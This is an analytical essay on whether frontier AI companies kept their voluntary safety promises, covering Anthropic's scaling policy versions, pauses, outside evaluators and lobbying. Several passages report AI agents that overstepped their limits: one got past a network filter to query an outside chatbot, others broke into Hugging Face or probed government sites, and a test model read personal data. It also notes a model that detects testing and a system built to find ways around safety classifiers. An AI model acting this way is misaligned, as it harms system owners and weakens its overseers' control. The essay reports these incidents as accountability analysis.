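In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, did not need the ASL-3 safeguards, so it switched them on as a precaution. They include classifiers, separate AI programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into providing such material without something very much like the RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other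 priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security half of the promise is less impressive, because Anthropic loosened the standard shortly before meeting it. Eight days before switching on the safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop, according to its website's version history. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Karnofsky says some people had thought the company was aiming to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

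Anthropic also promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model, but only partly did so. By March 2025 it had described some higher levels of dangerous capability, including the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But it never clearly defined the safeguards for ASL-4, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies, written for the research organisation GovAI.

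The testing promises held up better. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed around the sixfold margin. The company reported these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, arguing that short deadlines led to rushed work.

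### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company had already widened the policy's exception concerning rivals in version 2, adopted in October 2024.

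| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for the next level aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | The same | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals are less careful | No change, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones | Anthropic adopts the strictest safeguards only if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
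| More dangerous future models | Define the next level before reaching it | List safeguards for higher levels, though ASL-4 stays vague | Recommend that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety |

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful, whereas under version 2 it started from strict ones and could relax them if rivals were careless. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons.

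Anthropic promised two kinds of document in place of the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other work. The company grades itself on these goals and describes them as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must explain how dangerous its models are and why the benefits justify the risks. Risk Reports also cover some models used only inside Anthropic, which matters because a model can do harm before it is released.

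Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is good enough. If the company wants to go ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors but owns no shares in it. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

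Anthropic has also retained a conditional duty to delay. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI and Google are so close behind that Anthropic could rarely have the clear evidence required, so this promise may never require it to delay.

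### The company's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* also quotes him as saying that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The article reports the change alongside a Pentagon ultimatum from the same week demanding unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. The ultimatum probably didn't cause the change, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year.

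In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. In practice, it could rarely tell whether a model had reached one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrive before such trials finish. The company adds that the American government had become less interested in regulation, and that some of the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

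Karnofsky adds that the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Most people took the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and he saw no way to achieve this without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could therefore badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

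This is the best argument for the change, but it is also an unsettling admission, because it means that staff were judging their own models while knowing that one answer would have serious consequences for the company. In February 2026, two weeks before publishing version 3, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3 then removed that threshold.

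However, the pressure Karnofsky describes is as much a reason to let someone else make the judgement as to drop the penalty. An outside body could have decided when a model crossed the threshold. The higher safeguards would have been no easier to achieve, so the rule might still have needed to change, but Anthropic would not have been the only judge of when its own rule applied.

The threshold for a highly capable model in version 3 is essentially the upper research threshold from version 2, which Karnofsky says would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled, but it measures from a later starting period than the policy does, so the estimate doesn't settle the question. If Cotra is right, the promise would have taken effect less than a year after Anthropic dropped it,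 unless the company had used the exception for careless rivals.

### Was it ever a promise?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it adopted the policy. He says he always expected it to change, and regrets that people treat revisions as dishonourable. He also admits that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

In 2023 Anthropic itself called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "public commitment" and described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic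 harm without adequate safeguards.

The company always reserved the right to revise the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting the trust. But removing the duty to pause is a bigger change than the mostly incremental updates the company told readers to expect in 2023, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests.

Version 1 of the policy was a real promise. Anthropic was free to change it, but people who had relied on it could fairly complain. Version 2 made the promise conditional by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a dangerous rival had none, though the company kept summarising the policy in the old terms. Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, before admitting that anything required it to pause, so it is more accurate to say that it revoked the promise than that it secretly broke it.

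Mowshowitz is more critical of the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but says the company still broke promises that people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. From now on, he writes, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He doesn't want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, but says people who break promises should still be held accountable.

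In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He had asked them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, and they offered the RSP as the explicit commitment to hold the company to. Another commenter says many people made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause if the danger grew too great. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in this, but that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

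His request is fair, though people seldom keep records of why they took a job. One specific case comes from a customer, an engineer who says in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that he built his workflow on Anthropic's models and recommended the company by name, partly because of the promise to pause. He also points out that the promise was in place when investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion and gone when they valued it at $380 billion. He doesn't claim that the money caused the change, and the loosening began with version 2, well before the later valuations.

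As another commenter points out, Karnofsky isn't a disinterested witness. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and so has a large indirect stake in the company's success. But he also admits several things in his post that don't help Anthropic, such as that he doesn't expect any frontier company to pause significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Those admissions are easier to believe than his optimism about the new version.

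### OpenAI's computing pledge and its framework

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. The company pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

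Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20 percent of the computing power the company had in 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the amount pledged to the team would be 2 percent of the total. The announcement also gave no yearly schedule, so outsiders had no set dates for checking whether the team had received its share.

Anthropic published its reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, and it replaced the promise. OpenAI, according to Fortune, failed to hand over what it had pledged. Anthropic's record is better on this point, though its promise was also more important.

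OpenAI's Preparedness Framework looks more like the RSP. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models for dangerous abilities and promised to stop developing any that it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards. The April 2025 revision added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements when a rival is less careful. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it promised to stay more protective than the rival.

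Anthropic had added a similar exception six months before OpenAI did, though critics often cite OpenAI's clause as evidence that it is less serious than Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic went further and made most of its higher standards depend from the start on what its rivals do. Going by the wording alone, neither company now promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do.

In September 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a much more dangerous model, Astra, which had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Releasing Astra despite the testers' doubts didn't necessarily break the framework, because the 2025 version lets OpenAI go ahead with a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. So OpenAI may have followed its own procedure even though the evidence behind the decision was weak.

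### Late papers at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google had agreed in 2023, at the White House's request, to publish such reports for significant new models, and in Seoul in 2024 it had promised to be open about its safety work. In August 2025, in a letter organised by PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it had called the March release experimental. But the public could already use the model, so it's hard to see why its safety information should have waited.

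Elon Musk's xAI also signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that applied only to unspecified future models, and said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, and published both the card and a finished framework in late August. The missed deadline gives outsiders little reason to expect xAI to delay a model over safety concerns.

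### What the scorecards measure

The most systematic check on the companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They used a detailed rubric and only public evidence to score 16 companies on the eight commitments the Biden administration had obtained from them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

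Scoring companies on public evidence helps to explain that result, because a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. It may also inflate OpenAI's score, because OpenAI publishes a lot. The superalignment pledge wasn't one of the eight commitments, so OpenAI lost no marks for it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The experts use a wide range of evidence, including surveys that the companies fill in themselves. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers got about a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index grades the quality of a company's practices as well as whether it keeps its promises, so a company could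 keep every promise and still get a D because it had promised too little. The grades predate version 3 of the RSP and the release of Astra.

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul promises were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's in early 2026, which allows a rough check. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, four of the sixteen signatories were about a year late by that count. The count doesn't show how many of the 12 follow their frameworks.

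### Which promises last

Companies have kept their promises to publish better than their other safety promises, perhaps because these are easy to keep and a missing document is easy to notice. Google and xAI published what they had promised, though late. The weakness of these promises is that each company decides what its documents include. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic expressed more confidence than in the private version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

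Promises to test models have mostly lasted too, but they leave the company to interpret the results. That mattered little when models were clearly harmless, but it matters more now that Anthropic finds its own thresholds ambiguous and Astra can often detect when it is being tested.

Anthropic's record on holding back is mixed. It made the ASL-3 safeguards a condition of release, at what it calls a reasonable cost, but gave up the duty to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind for years. Karnofsky thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and his Roadmap has had some early successes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed a goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself,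 by comparing the system with outsiders who had looked for the same weaknesses to earn rewards.

But a company that promises only what it expects to achieve will never promise to stop when stopping is very expensive, and that is the promise people most want from it. A company can still hold back without having promised to. In April 2026 Anthropic amended the RSP to make clear that it could still pause, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No rule required that pause, so the company can end it when it likes.

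Outsiders should therefore ask of any new promise what the company would have to give up to keep it in the worst case, and who decides whether the worst case has arrived. The promise to admit embedded evaluators does fairly well, because a company can keep it without giving up much and can't easily hide that it has shut the evaluators out. It would be stronger if the evaluators could also declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in April, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

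A promise to stop would need more protection, such as a commitment to give a year's notice before weakening it. Employees who had relied on the promise could then leave, and governments could respond, before the change took effect. Anthropic published version 3 of its safety policy on the day it came into force, and its current rules allow it to do the same with version 4.

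## What the companies have given up for safety

Whether a company has kept its promises is a separate question from how much money it has given up for safety. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Amodei replied with a list of things the company had done for safety over the past year at a commercial cost, and claimed that they "far outweigh" Calvin's. Mowshowitz reprints both lists.

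### Calvin's list

| Calvin's complaint | Can outsiders check it? | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Partly | Ordinary business |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing | Roughly, from the prospectus | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development work | No, the measure is Anthropic's own | Ordinary business |
| Heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Only roughly | Ordinary business |
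| Version 3 of the RSP | Yes | Anthropic needs flexibility |
| A weaker compliance framework beside it | Yes | Anthropic needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration | Yes | Anthropic could have done better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Yes | Anthropic could have done better |
| A draft bill overriding parts of state law | Yes, since it leaked | Anthropic could have done better |

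The first four items are poor evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a sincere company would do the same things as one that only wanted to win. Amodei's claim that they predate his call for slower progress seems only partly true. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic finalised several computing agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October, so it was apparently still buying computing power after his essay of 12 September.

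The other five are more telling, because Anthropic could have run much the same business without them. Amodei took responsibility for the last three, though Mowshowitz understood him to think that the right number of mistakes isn't zero. All three either served Anthropic's interests or made its position look better. Honest mistakes should sometimes do the opposite, but Calvin was looking for mistakes that reflected badly on the company, so his three aren't a fair sample.

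### Amodei's list

| What Anthropic did | Can outsiders check it? | What it cost | Would self-interest explain it equally well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held Mythos back from February to June | Mostly | Sales and part of its lead | Partly, since a hacking disaster would have hurt it |
| Ran strict filters against biological weapons | Yes, by using the model | Customers in biology | Not fully, since rivals gain by being looser |
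| Refused the Department of War's demands | Yes | Government business | Not easily |
| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | The rule, but not the lost sales | "Significant short-term business" | Partly, since some buyers are rivals |
| Supported controls on chip exports to China | Yes | Trouble with industry partners | Yes, since they hold back competitors |
| Backed state AI laws and a government power to block models | Partly | Intense public attacks | Partly |
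| Published long reports on risk | Yes, apart from redactions | Staff time | Yes, since they reassure customers |
| Gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Yes | Perhaps $75 billion | Hard to say |

The gift of stock may be the most expensive item, since 5 percent of the company was worth about $75 billion at the listing price. But giving shares away doesn't make a model safer. It also leaves the founders in control of the company, because the fund's shares carry no votes, as Mowshowitz explains in his reading of the prospectus.

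Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, and he accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot to make them. But he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions, including in ways the public couldn't see. The first three acts in the table are the hardest to explain by self-interest.

### Mythos

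Amodei says it would have been "much more economically rational" to sell Mythos to everyone at once than to limit it to selected partners from February to June. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic said in April it would not release Mythos generally, and that it opened a safeguarded version to the public in June. The February date and the size of the lead come from Anthropic.

Nobody outside the company can calculate the lost sales. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it grew very fast despite the delay, though it might have grown faster without it. A company that feared only lawsuits and bad publicity might also have waited, but probably not for four months if its rivals were close behind and it could have released the model sooner with weaker filters.

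The precautions had gaps. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

A more serious limitation is that a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it in its own research. In its August risk report, Anthropic described a stronger internal system, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic carried on internally, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first. Holding a model back from the public protects people from hackers, but it does much less for those whose main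 fear is recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside the company.

### Filters that frustrate biologists

Amodei says Anthropic has seen worrying results in tests of whether its models help people make biological weapons, and has blocked what may have been real attempts. It therefore wants its filters to miss almost nothing. Such filters will also block many people with harmless questions, because harmless questions are far more common than dangerous ones. If 10 million biology questions include ten dangerous ones, a filter that catches all ten and wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest blocks about 100,000 harmless questions.

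Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking the newly released Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June triggered a switch to a less capable model, though the same question later got a normal answer. Amodei says months of work on the filters have not solved the problem, and that he finds it particularly frustrating as a biologist.

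This is probably the best evidence on his list. Anyone with an account can check it, Anthropic makes the sacrifice again every day, and competitors use it in their sales pitches. Anthropic has a selfish reason to fear an attack traced to Claude, but that doesn't fully explain its choice, because its rivals face the same danger and have chosen looser filters.

Another restriction in the same model is much easier to explain by self-interest. Anthropic had planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. Researchers were furious, and within about a day the company promised to switch such users openly to an older model instead. The restriction slows Anthropic's competitors, though Anthropic could argue that it also slows a dangerous race.

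### The Department of War

Anthropic had worked closely with the American military before they fell out. An account from Fudan University says Anthropic won a defence contract in July 2025, which made Claude the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons.

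In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which can also discourage military contractors from using its products. Amodei wrote in October that he didn't want to reignite the conflict, and said only that the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future. Refusing may have pleased staff and some customers, but a company that wanted only profit would be unlikely to defy a government that buys from it and could regulate it.

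Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, had already argued in March that the dispute didn't make Amodei very different from Altman. He called the refusal courageous, but pointed out that the military had been using Claude to choose targets, presumably with Anthropic's consent, and that Amodei objected only to doing so without humans in the loop. Marcus doubted that this safeguard was worth much, because if an AI system proposes 80 targets an hour, as news reports claimed, the people checking them will be rushed and will tend to trust it. He also complained that Amodei, much like Altman, makes extravagant predictions and quietly moves the dates.

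Marcus is right that the two limits still allowed a great deal of military use. But Anthropic made a sacrifice by defending them, and he admits that he would choose Amodei if forced to choose between the two men. His more damaging point is that Anthropic dropped its core safety pledge, which might have obliged it to stop training, in the same month that it accepted a fight with its own government over surveillance and weapons. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will turn down a powerful customer on principle, but weak evidence that it would fall behind its rivals to reduce existential risk.

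### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has made sacrifices too, most of them after accidents. On 21 July it admitted that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August it slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company also imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days after restarting that run.

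The September pause was broader. It followed an incident, though news reports differ on which one. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

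No law required OpenAI to stop. But a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reason to expect lawsuits and investigations, and would probably pause whether or not its leaders feared extinction. These pauses are therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives than their breadth suggests.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, is better evidence. The company had planned to release the model in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI acted on what it found before customers had the model. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, but companies often release flawed products and fix them later.

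It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. The company said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. By its own figures, its agents were doing research tasks in October, so either it had allowed some tool use again or those agents ran on models the pause didn't cover. In November it gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it could have trained before the pause. Mowshowitz was already expecting a version 6.2 of Astra in late October. Some of the paused work has probably restarted, but outsiders can't tell when, or which safeguards satisfied the company.

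### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to hold itself to a higher standard, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic says its own delay did not follow an accident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model.

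Five weeks earlier, investors had read about a delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the prospectus described a delay of more than a month and attributed it to the need to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, which seems likely. Anthropic would want to protect its weights even if it didn't fear AI, because they are among its most valuable property. The part of the delay attributed to security is therefore weaker evidence of concern for humanity than the part attributed to alignment.

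The prospectus also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had reached real computer systems during tests, because a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. One model gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. Amodei's claim that no incident caused the delay could still be true, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, had recent accidents to worry about.

Anthropic is using the delay for substantial work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The second group alone is roughly 2 percent of its workforce of about 5,300, and a larger share of its technical staff. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than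 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using important new algorithms in training, it plans to assess whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China. The real loss is smaller, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei admits in the notes to his essay that this research will make up some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

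Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. They could also see that Anthropic was still releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. Anthropic has since paused the general release of newer models, which could affect its revenue sooner than delaying a training run would.

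The 14-day rule is a smaller sacrifice. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every ten weeks, its capabilities researchers would have the newest model for eight of those weeks and the previous one for the other two. Under the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, they would have the newest model for only ten days in every seventy, and under a 90-day wait they would always be at least one model behind.

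Anthropic can say that a longer wait would hurt it too much unless its rivals had to wait as well. Amodei also describes the 14 days as an experiment that the company may extend. The experiment may be most useful for showing whether the rule is workable, since someone has to decide which research counts as safety work. For example, methods for making a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product.

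### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The essay also names nobody to check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. Tech Trenches supports its objection with Amodei's own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The objection is right about the present arrangements, but it doesn't show that the delay was invented. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes it credible that there was a delay, but not that it was exactly as long as stated, and it gives no assurance about the 14-day rule, which Anthropic announced after the listing.

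Anthropic has already let in outsiders who could check both measures. On 15 October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. A training schedule or a record of which jobs used a model doesn't obviously fall under these exceptions, so the six could probably verify both measures if they asked and had the time.

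They could also publish their findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. So far only METR has this level of access. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

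The public knows much more about the terms of this scheme than about its results. METR's November report is not one of those results. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that the work behind the report began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. The report's heavy redactions are a reason for caution about how Anthropic will treat the next report.

The number of evaluators is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. Anthropic has roughly 880 employees for each METR evaluator. John Strand, who owns another security company, called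 the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell and Strand can both be right, since six people could easily check a start date but not everything else that matters.

In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's own scheme as a promise, while METR was already working in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI's September pause would be a good first subject for its evaluators.

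### The spending continues

Anthropic is delaying one model while paying for the capacity to train many more. The Wall Street Journal article that Mowshowitz quotes puts its computing commitments at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites the same newspaper for $475 billion, and Mowshowitz's own total is roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts, and it must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity.

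The SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. That comes to more than $4 billion over six weeks. Anthropic can still use the chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

The contracts also make the delay a weaker signal. A company that expected to slow down for years would try to keep the right to buy less computing power. Anthropic has instead committed to purchases that it needs fast-growing revenue to pay for.

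Anthropic's research is also speeding up much more than the delay slows it down. If METR is right that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, it could stop work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's agents also kept improving at research tasks through October, despite the company's pauses.

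Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

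Anthropic could afford to stop for much longer than six weeks. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it paid the Journal's total of $450 billion for computing in equal yearly amounts, these reserves would cover two to three years of those bills with no revenue, though not wages or other costs. With Mowshowitz's higher total, they would last 14 to 20 months. A long pause would be more likely to make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and its shareholders lose much of what they paid for, than to bankrupt it.

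## What the companies have asked of lawmakers

A law that slowed every frontier company at once would remove much of Anthropic's commercial reason for keeping its pauses short, because its American rivals couldn't use the time to overtake it. It would also help OpenAI, whose safety framework lets it relax its safeguards when competitors are careless. A company that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone should therefore want such a law and accept some clumsy drafting to get it. If it praises regulation in general but opposes each bill that might pass, fear of its rivals probably isn't its main reason for not slowing down.

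A company's position on a bill is an imperfect test of its sincerity about AI risk. It may support a bill because it expects the bill to fail, or because the bill would hurt its rivals more. It may also have honest objections to a bad bill. So it matters which provisions the company tried to change, as well as which side it took.

### Two California bills

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. The next year OpenAI had the chance to support a milder measure, California's SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so it would almost certainly have covered OpenAI's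 main American rivals too.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose his California AI safety bill (OpenAI, 2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted a "clear federal framework" and warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress was not close to passing such a framework, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no binding rules over state rules. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. Elon Musk, who already ran xAI, supported the bill.

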